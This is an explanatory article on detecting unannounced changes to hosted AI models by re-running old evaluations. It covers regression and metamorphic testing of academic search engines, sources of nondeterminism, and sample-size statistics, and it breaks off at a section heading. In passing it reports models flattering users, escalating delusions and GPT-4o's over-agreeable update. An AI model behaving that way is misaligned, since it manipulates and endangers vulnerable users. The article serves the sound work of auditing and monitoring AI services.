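# Re-running old evaluations to detect unannounced changes in hosted AI models

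## What it means to re-test a service someone else runs

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and customers can reach it only over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The provider can change the model, or anything around it, at any time, with or without an announcement. When it makes a silent change, users aren't told, and the name under which they request the model stays the same. Anyone who has kept the questions and scores from an old evaluation can check for silent changes by running the evaluation again and comparing the results.

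Suppose a hosted model scores 84% on a team's 400 questions in April. In October the team sends the same questions to the same model name and the score is 79%, which is twenty more wrong answers. Part of the gap may be chance, since these models can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The test may also have changed, perhaps because a colleague rewrote the script that extracts the answers, a software library changed a default setting, or the team grades with another language model and that model changed. Another possibility is that the service itself changed. Finally, providers may serve different configurations to different regions, accounts or trial groups at the same time, so the October account may have received a version that already existed in April.

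In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how far ChatGPT models encourage delusional thinking over 20-turn conversations with a simulated user. In early October 2025 they sent 14 opening prompts to two OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a named model) and compared the results with those the benchmarking project SpiralBench had obtained from the same endpoints in mid-August. The GPT-4o endpoint behaved much as before. In August the GPT-5 endpoint had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, as helpful behaviour, such as pushback and referral to outside help. In October the ratio was roughly the inverse.

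Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but a swing of that size is hard to attribute to chance. A fault in the test would probably have shifted the results for both models, and GPT-4o's stayed steady, so the remaining explanation is a change in the service. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider can point the endpoint's name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", to updated versions. OpenAI therefore broke no promise, but anyone still relying on the August result in October was wrong.

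### What an ordinary regression test takes for granted

Software engineers call this kind of check regression testing. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, describe it as a comparison between two versions of a program, P and its successor P′, meant to give confidence that new features have not interfered with old ones. In the simplest procedure, an engineer runs every test in an existing suite, T, on P′ and looks for results that differ from the expected ones. For example, if P squares numbers and a test in T uses the input 7, P′ should return 49.

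Testers call the rule that decides whether an output passes the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines it as a function from a sequence of inputs and observed outputs to true or false, with a probabilistic version that returns a number between 0 and 1. Regression testing gets its oracle with little effort by assuming that everything the previous version did was right. That assumption fails where the developers meant to change the behaviour, because the old test is then obsolete and failing it is not a fault. An engineer with the specification can tell an obsolete test from a broken program, but a customer whose hosted model starts refusing a request it used to fulfil often cannot, because the refusal may be the new policy.

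Unlike the customer, the engineer also knows when P became P′, usually has a list of the edits, and can reinstall P and run T on it again. That rerun would show whether the test had changed rather than the program. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) compares a hosted model's name with the hash of a program file, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. The hash identifies one exact program, while the model name only routes a request to whatever the provider is serving that day. The customer therefore has to work out from the model's behaviour whether anything changed, whereas the engineer already knows about the change and is checking whether it made behaviour worse.

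The problem of re-testing software that someone else controls predates AI. Yoo and Harman warned that third-party components make regression testing hard because their users cannot see inside them. Li and Rainer (2022), in *Academic Search Engines*, treated published literature searches as regression tests for 42 search engines that they did not control. With hosted models, according to Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) in *Test Before You Deploy*, developers also lose a convention that software supply chains depend on, which is that a new version of a component carries a new version number and the developer who uses it tests it and decides when to adopt it.

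Testers call a system a black box when they can observe only its inputs and outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the most limited form of this access for language models. The user submits text and a temperature setting and receives the answer, but cannot see the model's internal parameters.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A different draw early in an answer can change everything after it.

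The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set it out, a token i with logit zᵢ has probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Log probability |
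|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.41 |
| no | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 | −1.41 |
| maybe | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −2.41 |

A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it across more of them. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same request should give the same answer every time. In practice, hosted models still vary a little, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together.

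The last column gives the log probability (logprob), the natural logarithm of the probability at T = 1. Some providers return logprobs for the most likely tokens along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs.

Logprobs matter for re-testing because text hides small changes. Say the provider adjusts the model and the logit for "yes" slips from 2 to 1.8. At temperature 0 the answer is still "yes", and the re-run finds nothing. At temperature 1 the share of "yes" answers falls from 67% to 62%, and a tester would need well over a thousand repeats on each date to establish that reliably. The logprob moves from −0.41 to −0.48 on the first request. (Real logprobs fluctuate too, so one reading would not settle it.)

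This makes it hard to use stored outputs as the test oracle. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, on labelling comments as toxic or not, and treated each pair of an older and a newer model as an update. Across these updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of cases where overall accuracy rose, at least one formerly right answer turned wrong. A rule that failed an update for any newly wrong answer would therefore reject nearly all updates, including improvements. Ma and colleagues propose testing groups of similar inputs instead, and failing an update only when a group's score falls by more than a set amount.

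They also found that the wording of the prompt can determine whether a re-test shows improvement or decline. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when two worked examples were added to the same instruction.

### Where a service can change

A hosted model's name refers to several parts working together. Ristea and Mavroudis include the weights, system prompts, retrieval components, misuse classifiers, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and routing. They note that providers update these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four layers.

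The lowest layer of a hosted service is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that it uses to compute its logits. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same through the update and its rollback, which came within four days because the model had become conspicuously agreeable.

The serving stack is the hardware, software, routing and sampling code that produce answers from a model's weights. The same weights can produce slightly different probabilities on different hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that samples answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed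 and that it had switched to another hardware supplier.

Safety filters screen or redirect requests. OpenAI, for instance, built a router that sends particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A tester whose prompts involve self-harm may therefore be measuring a different model from the one she selected. Kirgis and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot test the router automatically at scale.

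The product layer is what an application adds around the model: default settings, memory of past conversations, and the system prompt. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the application places before the user's message. Chauvin and colleagues report that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Two of the changes were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

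Testing through the API mostly bypasses the product layer, so the results can differ greatly from what the app would produce. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios through the ChatGPT app and through the API endpoints that OpenAI offers for studying the app's models. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The human graders agreed only moderately with one another, though the main findings held whichever grader was used. An API re-run can therefore show no change when the app has changed, or show a change when the app has not.

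### Changed, worse, and why

The team with the lower October score wants to know whether anything in the service has changed, whether it has got worse at something that matters, and what caused the difference. People tend to treat these as one question, but each needs different evidence.

A service has changed if its distribution of responses has changed. Chauvin and colleagues count two services as equivalent only if these distributions match for every prompt, and they deliberately don't try to separate one source of change from another. This standard is strict enough to include changes that many users would never notice, such as lowering a model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which Leshin and colleagues did to check their monitor.

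Whether the service has got worse depends on the task. Ma and colleagues compared text-davinci-002 with its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released openly under a new name. Accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points on average for general online comments but fell by 16.8 points for discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Two teams that each used one of these test sets would have reached opposite conclusions about the same update, each correct for its own task.

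An outsider usually can't find out why a service changed. In the Parasail case, the monitor dated the change, but the explanation came from the company. Without such help, people guess. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed all their tests one day and failed one of them the next, which they took as a hint of silent infrastructure changes. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and also report that identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another, so chance explains the result about as well.

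Developers mostly need to know whether a change in the model harms their own application. A program that expects only structured data will break if the model starts adding a helpful sentence of explanation, even if the model's score on a general benchmark has risen.

Researchers need to know about any change, even a harmless one. If a second group queries the same endpoint and fails to reproduce a published result, the first group may have been wrong, the two methods may differ, or the provider may have changed the system in between. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the second group cannot tell which if the model's name does not always refer to the same system.

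Safety evaluators' and regulators' assessments cover only the model they tested. An auditor who examines a model before its release may then have to establish that the public is getting the same one. Ristea and Mavroudis read the European Union's AI Act as assuming that an audit stays informative until someone declares a change. Late in 2025, after reports that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, authorities in Europe and the United States acted against its developer, xAI, and it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which had replaced it. An auditor who cannot detect changes must either repeat the whole audit on a fixed timetable or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. A reliable test for changes that took little work would let her repeat the full audit only when the system has changed.

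## Re-running 621 published searches on 42 academic search engines

Like hosted AI models, academic search engines are black boxes that their owners can change at any time. They are good for trying out re-testing because researchers have published so many of the queries they ran. Researchers writing a systematic review try to find every study on a question, and guidelines call for a search that others can reproduce, so most publish their query. A query may join dozens of terms with AND, OR and NOT. Many also use wildcards, symbols that stand for any run of letters (engin* matches "engine" and "engineering").

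Li and Rainer collected 621 reviews in software engineering, starting from reviews of reviews and following their references. They took the query with the most operators from each review and ran it again. They covered 42 engines, leaving out those that had closed or that they couldn't reach. The reviews differed widely in their terms and settings, so Li and Rainer count every run as an independent test case and the whole collection as one large regression test. They ran the searches by hand on the engines' websites because digital libraries commonly forbid automated crawling and few offer a complete API. They put their logs online.

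### Queries that stopped working, and some that started

The plainest evidence of change came from features that earlier authors had used, or had complained of lacking.

| Engine | Earlier papers | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceDirect | Long queries, wildcards and more than eight operators worked | No wildcards, at most 500 characters, at most eight operators per field |
| SpringerLink | Users could search within keywords and abstracts | Only titles, and unreliably |
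| IEEE Xplore | At most six wildcards | At most seven wildcards |
| IEEE Xplore | Long queries failed, as late as 2015 | Long queries work |
| ACM Digital Library | No keyword search before 2015 | Keyword search works |

Li and Rainer inferred these changes by comparing what earlier authors reported with what the engines allowed in 2022, which dates the changes only loosely. A review published in 2018 had used more than eight operators on ScienceDirect, while Li (2021), in *Stop Building Castles on a Swamp!*, listed a limit of eight. The limit was probably introduced between the two searches, but the papers don't narrow the date further. The change to IEEE Xplore's wildcard limit can be dated more closely, because Li had recorded a limit of six only the year before the 2022 comparison.

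ScienceDirect's limits may have made its search faster, which most visitors would welcome, but they broke queries in many existing reviews. Li and Rainer therefore recommend backward-compatible updates, which keep earlier features working so that old queries still run. They also want the libraries to agree on a common query syntax, possibly through an independent committee.

### What the reviews' authors left out

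A regression test needs the old input, the old settings and the old result. In the 2021 paper, Li checked how many of 311 reviews supplied them. The queries from 133 reviews (43%) still ran. When Li also required the same search fields and publication period, 39 reviews remained, and 15 of those (under 5% of the 311) gave a similar number of hits.

Much of this loss came from how the reviews reported their searches, not from the engines. The search fields or the period was missing from 204 reviews, and the number of results from each engine was also often missing. Nine reviews referred readers to outside documents for the details, but only one of those documents was still available. One team had built a website to make its review repeatable, but only the homepage was left when Li looked.

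Li also set a generous threshold for "similar", accepting any difference of less than a factor of ten. One search of titles and abstracts in IEEE Xplore had reportedly found 234 papers published up to 2014, so any result from 24 to 2,339 would have passed. Li searched more broadly, across all the metadata, but found only 21, so the search failed. Growth of the library doesn't explain the drop, because new publications can only add hits. Li concluded that something was wrong but could not tell whether the original authors had misreported their search or the library had changed since.

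### Bugs that show up without an old result

The 13 bugs that Li and Rainer found in eight engines don't depend on these unreliable old hit counts. They describe each bug as a short list of steps, with the date they last tried them. For several bugs, the evidence is a pair of searches whose results should agree but don't.

In July 2022 the ACM library treated a space between two words as OR, so searching for `software engineering`, without quotation marks, should have given the same results as `software OR engineering`. The first search returned 446,113 results and the second returned 448,696. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct count or what the library returned in 2015.

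On ScienceDirect, a search for software OR engineering AND empirical returned 3,686,632 results, and putting the whole query inside redundant parentheses cut that to 525,335. Li and Rainer then grouped the terms in both possible ways. Grouping "engineering AND empirical" returned 3,686,634 results and grouping "software OR engineering" returned 754,504, so 525,335 matches neither reading of the query. The original search and its nearest match differ by two results, which may only mean that new records arrived between searches. A tester therefore has to decide how large a difference matters, even when the inputs are equivalent. ACM's difference of 2,583 looks too large to come from new records, though it could arise if the library only estimates its totals.

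These bugs existed in July 2022, but they cannot be called regressions because there is no evidence that the two ACM searches ever agreed. Only the comparison with earlier papers gives evidence of change.

Testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. Instead of comparing an output with a known right answer, they check a relation that should hold between the outputs of related inputs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Automated functional testing of online search services*, applied it to Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft's Live Search. If every page that satisfies query X₂ also satisfies query X₁, then

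Count(X₂) ≤ Count(X₁)

Adding a required word to a search should never raise the number of results, but Google reported about 59 pages for "leakless dearer" and about 169 for "leakless dearer negative". Adding an alternative with OR should never lower the number, but Live Search found 11,783 results for "GLIF" and none for "GLIF OR 5Y4W".

Zhou and colleagues considered innocent explanations for the anomaly. The index might have changed between the two Google searches, so they repeated them at once and got the same anomaly. The totals on the first page are estimates, so they clicked through to the last page, where the count was 58 for the broader search and 165 for the narrower one. Of those 165 pages, 119 were missing from the broader search's results. They could not rule out that the two searches had reached different servers with different databases, though they thought it unlikely. By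 the time the paper came out, many of the anomalies had disappeared, but new ones kept appearing whenever they ran the tool with new inputs.

A metamorphic check misses any change that leaves the service consistent with itself. If an engine dropped a tenth of its pages evenly overnight, every relation above could still hold. Testers can learn more by running the same checks on two dates and comparing how often they fail. Andrade, Santos and colleagues did this in *On Applying Metamorphic Testing* because IEEE upgraded its search engine on 31 July, in the middle of their study. They ran each check 990 times in June and another 990 times after the upgrade.

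In one check, Andrade and colleagues added the title of the top result to the query and expected the same paper to come top again. This check failed about 16% of the time before the upgrade and 82% after it. In a looser version, the paper only had to appear somewhere in the results, and the failure rate fell from 13% to 5%. The upgraded engine therefore found the requested paper more often but ranked it first much less often. They didn't need to store any old lists of results to show this, because they compared only the failure rates.

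### Telling a changed engine from changed contents

A search index grows every day, so hit counts rise even when the search engine is working correctly. In *MEDLINE search retrieval issues*, Burns, Nix and colleagues (2021) sent 29 sets of equivalent queries every month for a year, from October 2018, to five websites that offer MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. They limited some of the queries to publications up to 2015 to try to exclude the effect of this growth. For the subject heading "neoplasms", the median change over the year was 16,551 records without the date limit and 17 with it.

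The date limit worked well, but 39 of the 45 queries that used it still returned different counts at different times of the year. Burns and colleagues traced part of the variation to journals that publish an article online and then again in a numbered issue, sometimes years later. One such article appeared online in 2015 but entered MEDLINE only in 2019, so it showed up as a new result in a search whose results should not have changed.

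Some counts changed much more than the rest. On Web of Science, one query returned between 12,652 and 13,021 records each month up to April, then between 619 and 629 from May. In the same month, a second query gained nearly 40,000 records and a third fell to zero. Burns and colleagues never found out why. Until then the counts had been in line with those from the other four websites, which draw on the same MEDLINE records, so the cause was most likely in Web of Science itself. Running the searches monthly also dated the change to within a month, whereas a comparison with old publications can leave its date uncertain by years.

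Judit Bar-Ilan, an information scientist, had been repeating web searches since the 1990s. Orduña-Malea (2020), in *Crossing the Academic Ocean?*, counts 47 publications by her on search engines. For *Search Engine Results over Time* (Bar-Ilan, 1999), she ran the query "informetrics OR informetric" on the six largest engines every month in the first half of 1998. Some pages that an engine had found in one round were missing from a later one, although they still existed and were still relevant.

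When a page dropped out of the results, Bar-Ilan checked the page itself, which a simple before-and-after comparison does not do. *Methods for Measuring Search Engine Performance over Time* defines a "mishandled" address as one that vanishes from the results although the page is still online and still satisfies the query. The check therefore separates the search engine's faults from changes in the web.

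Bar-Ilan also showed that a single re-run can mislead. For *Evaluating the stability of the search tools Hotbot and Snap*, she sent 20 queries on ten consecutive days to the two search tools, which drew on the same database. Snap's results were highly stable, while Hotbot's hit counts fluctuated widely from day to day. A tester who compared Hotbot's results on only two dates could easily have mistaken a fluctuation for a lasting change.

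Results can differ by place as well as by date. Pozsgai, Lövei and colleagues (2021), in *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature*, describe an accidental discovery in February 2018, when the same Web of Science query gave 2,394 hits in Hangzhou, 1,571 in Fuzhou and 7,447 in Denmark. They then had people at 12 institutions in eight countries run identical searches on a single day. Scopus gave everyone the same results, and so did PubMed, apart from six papers added in an update during the day. Web of Science results differed between institutions, most likely because the institutions had different licences. Google Scholar results varied most, sometimes between two computers at the same site.

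A re-test from a different institution could therefore show a large difference in Web of Science results even if the database itself had not changed. Pozsgai and colleagues advise researchers to report where and when they searched, along with the exact query and database. They also suggest depositing the full list of results in an open repository.

### What carries over to AI models

*Losing Confidence in Quality*, a 2019 paper, was an early example of re-testing AI services rather than search engines. It covered commercial computer vision services, which developers use to label images over the internet, and compared their labels for the same images at intervals. Both the labels and their confidence scores were "stable but not constant". The paper advises developers to test a service often with a set of images representative of their own application, and to keep such services out of safety-critical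 systems.

Published AI evaluations can serve as a record of past behaviour, as published reviews did. They include the questions, settings and scores for a named model at a known time, so they can be re-run even if nobody planned a re-test. They will also have similar gaps, since an evaluation published without its temperature or system prompt is as hard to repeat as a review published without its search fields.

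Having many test cases from unconnected groups also helps, because a bug in one team's scoring script can't affect the results of teams that wrote their own. Teams that share a benchmark or a grading model are less independent than they look. Public logs help for a similar reason. They let a tester score the old and new answers with the same script, whereas a tester who has only the old percentage must trust it.

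Checks that compare equivalent inputs can also be used on language models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies metamorphic testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. A simple check of this kind would be to reorder the options of a multiple-choice question and see whether the model still chooses the same one. A model may well fail some of these checks even when it hasn't changed, so a jump in the failure rate between two dates, as happened at IEEE, is much stronger evidence of change than a single failure.

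The analogy also assumes that outputs are repeatable, versions are identifiable, and changes are visible. These assumptions hold for most search engines but need checking for a hosted model.

Li and Rainer could run each query just once because the outputs were repeatable. In tests in early 2019, 26 of 28 academic search systems, all except Google Scholar and WorldWideScience, returned identical results when they received the same query again within seconds. Like those two systems, a hosted model can return different results for the same query, so a tester first has to measure how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

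Li and Rainer could identify the version fairly easily by recording the date of each test, because on most engines everyone who searches on a given day uses the same public website. The date is not enough for Web of Science, because its customers receive different services under that one name. The same may be true of a hosted model unless the provider offers a version that it promises to keep fixed.

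Users can often see that a search engine has changed, because a search field disappears or an error message mentions a new limit. Most of the changes in the table above came to light that way. Some faults are harder to notice. Li and Rainer found that IEEE Xplore reports "No results found" when a query for a particular field begins with a parenthesis, which a reviewer could easily take to mean that no studies exist. Changes to hosted models are usually hard to notice too, because the model accepts the same request as before and replies just as fluently.

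## How large a change a noisy re-run can detect

A re-run can reveal a change in a hosted model only if the change is distinguishable from the ordinary variation in the model's answers. The smallest detectable change depends on what causes that variation and how the re-run is designed.

### Why the same request gets different answers

Chauvin and colleagues distinguish intentional randomness, which comes from the random draw of each token, from unintentional randomness, which remains even at temperature 0 because the logits fluctuate. When they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, the logprobs of the possible first tokens varied around their averages.

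The fluctuation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1234, rounds to 1230, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces.

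In 2025 Horace He argued in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the order of additions varies mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core of a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) can do a whole sum alone. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the kernel (the small program that carries out the operation) may split each sum among several cores and add the parts at the end. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores because they can finish in an unpredictable sequence, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

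These tiny rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

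He then swapped in batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. On a smaller model, these kernels increased the time to generate 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42. Customers can't install them on a provider's servers. If a provider did, testers could compare texts at temperature 0, although the texts would also differ whenever the provider changed its GPUs or updated its software.

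*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a model's answers vary with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and the final answer.

### What users can still control

By late 2026 testers have fewer controls over this randomness than they once had. OpenAI used to let users send a seed, a number meant to make the system repeat the same random draws, and included in each response a "system fingerprint" that identified the configuration behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, marked both as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. The page also warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI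 models, says that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that they generally vary more when the limit on answer length is higher.

Users are also losing the ability to set the temperature. Anthropic warned in 2025 that even results at temperature 0 would not be fully deterministic. Now Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts temperature, top_p or top_k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The last two settings limit sampling to the most likely tokens, and Anthropic has withdrawn them for every model released after Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature while it is reasoning, according to LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models from one program. OpenAI doesn't let users turn that model's reasoning off.

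Old test scripts can mislabel their results without anyone noticing. OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5 but still fulfils the request, so a tester who re-runs a script from 2024 may record "temperature 0" for answers sampled at the model's default setting. OpenAI rejects such requests, which is less convenient but safer. In both cases, the tester can't turn off the sampling and has to allow for it in the statistics.

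### Three meanings of "unchanged"

A statistical test measures how surprising the results would be if a null hypothesis were true. Here the null hypothesis is some version of "nothing has changed", and there are at least three versions to choose from. In the table, pᵢ is the probability that the old service answers question i correctly, and qᵢ is the same probability for the new service.

| Null hypothesis | Formal statement | A change that leaves it true |
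|---|---|---|
| Same average score | The mean of pᵢ equals the mean of qᵢ | Twenty questions go from right to wrong and twenty others from wrong to right |
| Same result on each question | pᵢ = qᵢ for every question | Every answer stays correct but becomes twice as long |
| Same output distribution | For every prompt, every possible answer has the same probability as before | None |

Each hypothesis in the table implies the ones above it. If the distribution of answers is the same, so is the chance of a correct answer to each question, and therefore so is the average. The examples show that a hypothesis doesn't imply the ones below it.

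An average score is easy to test and is often what a developer cares about. Individual questions are harder. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, it will get it right on one attempt and wrong on the other in 18% of pairs of attempts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the model hasn't changed. To interpret a list of flipped answers, the tester therefore needs to know how many flips to expect by chance, and the simplest way to find out is to run the whole test twice on the same day.

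Testers often use a permutation test to check whether the output distribution has changed. They choose a measure of how different the old and new answers are, pool all the answers, and repeatedly split them at random into two groups. The p-value is the share of splits in which the two groups differ at least as much as the old and new answers did. The method needs few assumptions about the answers, but it covers only the prompts the tester sent. The strict definition of equivalence requires covering every prompt, which no finite test can do.

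### How many questions a re-run needs

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score that unlimited questions would give. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 percentage points. To get the standard error of the difference between two independent runs, the tester squares each run's standard error, adds the squares and takes the square root.

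The team's model scored 84% in April and 79% in October on 400 questions. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so the fall is 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the team can't claim a change from these two percentages alone.

To plan a test large enough, the team has to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means accepting a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. A power of 80% means catching a real change of a given size four times in five. In standard errors, the first requirement costs 1.96 and the second 0.84. The true change must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors, which is how *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* defines its minimum detectable drift. Setting the change d equal to 2.8 standard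 errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For a fall from 80% to 77%, this is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03², or about 2,900 questions in each run. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, does this calculation. Because d is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many questions. Raising the power to 90% takes about 35% more questions.

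### Pairing the questions

The figure of 2,900 treats the runs as independent, as though the tester had drawn new questions the second time. A re-run normally uses the same questions, so the tester can pair each new result with the old one. Questions with the same result on both dates then drop out, and only the flips matter. If a share f of the results flips, in either direction, the formula becomes approximately

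n = 2.8² × f / d²

With 10% of results flipping and the same fall of 3 points, the test needs about 870 questions. Around 57 of them would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

Pairing helps because questions differ in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the unpaired case to two students who sat the exam in different years. If one scored 50% and the other 60%, the second paper may just have been easier, whereas the same gap on the same paper means more. Formally, for scores A and B on one question,

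Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when both runs succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones, and this reduces the noise in the difference between their scores. The tester doesn't need to estimate the covariance separately. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error as the standard deviation of the per-question differences, divided by √n.

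The team's October run had 20 more wrong answers than its April run. A paired test divides this net change by the square root of the number of answers that flipped in either direction. If 30 answers turned wrong and 10 turned right, the result is 20/√40, or 3.2 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 600 comparisons. If 70 turned wrong and 50 turned right, it is 20/√120, or 1.8, no better than before. The fall passes the 5% test if no more than 104 of the 400 answers flipped. The same two percentages can therefore be strong or weak evidence, and the team can tell which only if it kept the April result for every question.

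The assumed flip rate of 10% may be too low. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p). For a model at 80%, this means flips on about 16% of questions, which raises the number of questions needed from 870 to about 1,400. Two runs of one unchanged model may disagree less than two different models do, especially at a low temperature, so it is better to measure f directly than to use a value from comparisons of different models.

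### Asking each question more than once

Wang divides the noise in a score into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions in the test. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Pairing the scores by question lowers this to 8 points, and also sampling many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

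Wang insists that evaluations account for data noise, because people usually want to know about an ability and not about 164 particular questions. But a tester looking for silent changes can ignore data noise. If the service hasn't changed, its expected score on every question is the same as before, so any difference between the two runs comes from prediction noise. Data noise matters again if the tester wants to say that the model has got worse at programming generally.

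If the April team asked each question only once, asking each one a hundred times in October reduces only October's share of the prediction noise. If single answers were equally noisy on both dates, the smallest detectable change shrinks by at most 29%, however many times the team repeats the questions in October. Anyone who expects to need a comparison later would therefore do better to repeat the questions now, while the version of interest is still running.

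The formulas also assume that the test has many independent questions. They rely on the normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using for error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Answers to questions about the same passage of text tend to be right or wrong together, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Repeated answers to one question are also correlated, and *evalci* groups them to avoid understating the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* used 30 questions in six wordings each and counted them as 30 independent items, not 180. It cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

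### Noise that more questions don't remove

*A Calibrated Instrument* checks error bars directly with a null test, in which each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice with nothing changed in between. On questions about self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected from a 5% error rate.

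That result came from two samples of the same configuration. When the study ran an unmodified model on different server instances, the readings varied by up to about 3 points. Some of this may be ordinary sampling noise, but it's a reason to doubt that two runs on one afternoon show all the variation between April and October. The study could run most of the models it compared side by side on one server, but a customer can't choose to do that.

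Variation between days limits how small a change a single re-run can detect. Suppose a service's true average moves from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point, for reasons other than an update. The difference between two one-day runs then has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, even with unlimited questions. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable change of about 4 points, so the 3-point fall in the earlier example would be too small to detect reliably. Spreading each run over five days lowers this minimum to 1.8 points. Asking 200 questions a day for five days can therefore detect a smaller change than asking 1,000 in one day.

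A grading model can drift too, and the formulas don't separate its drift from the service's. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem for continuous evaluations. To compare two dates, the tester can regrade the stored April answers with today's grader. If their score changes, the grader has changed, and a fair comparison uses today's grades for both sets of answers. A stable grader doesn't have to be perfect, because a bias that affects both dates equally mostly cancels out.

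A non-significant result doesn't show that the service is unchanged, so *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If a paired re-run of 400 questions shows a fall of 1 point, with 10% of results flipping, the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.6. The tester can then report that any change in the average is probably smaller than 3.6 points. Whether that is small enough depends on the application.

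### When only some requests are affected

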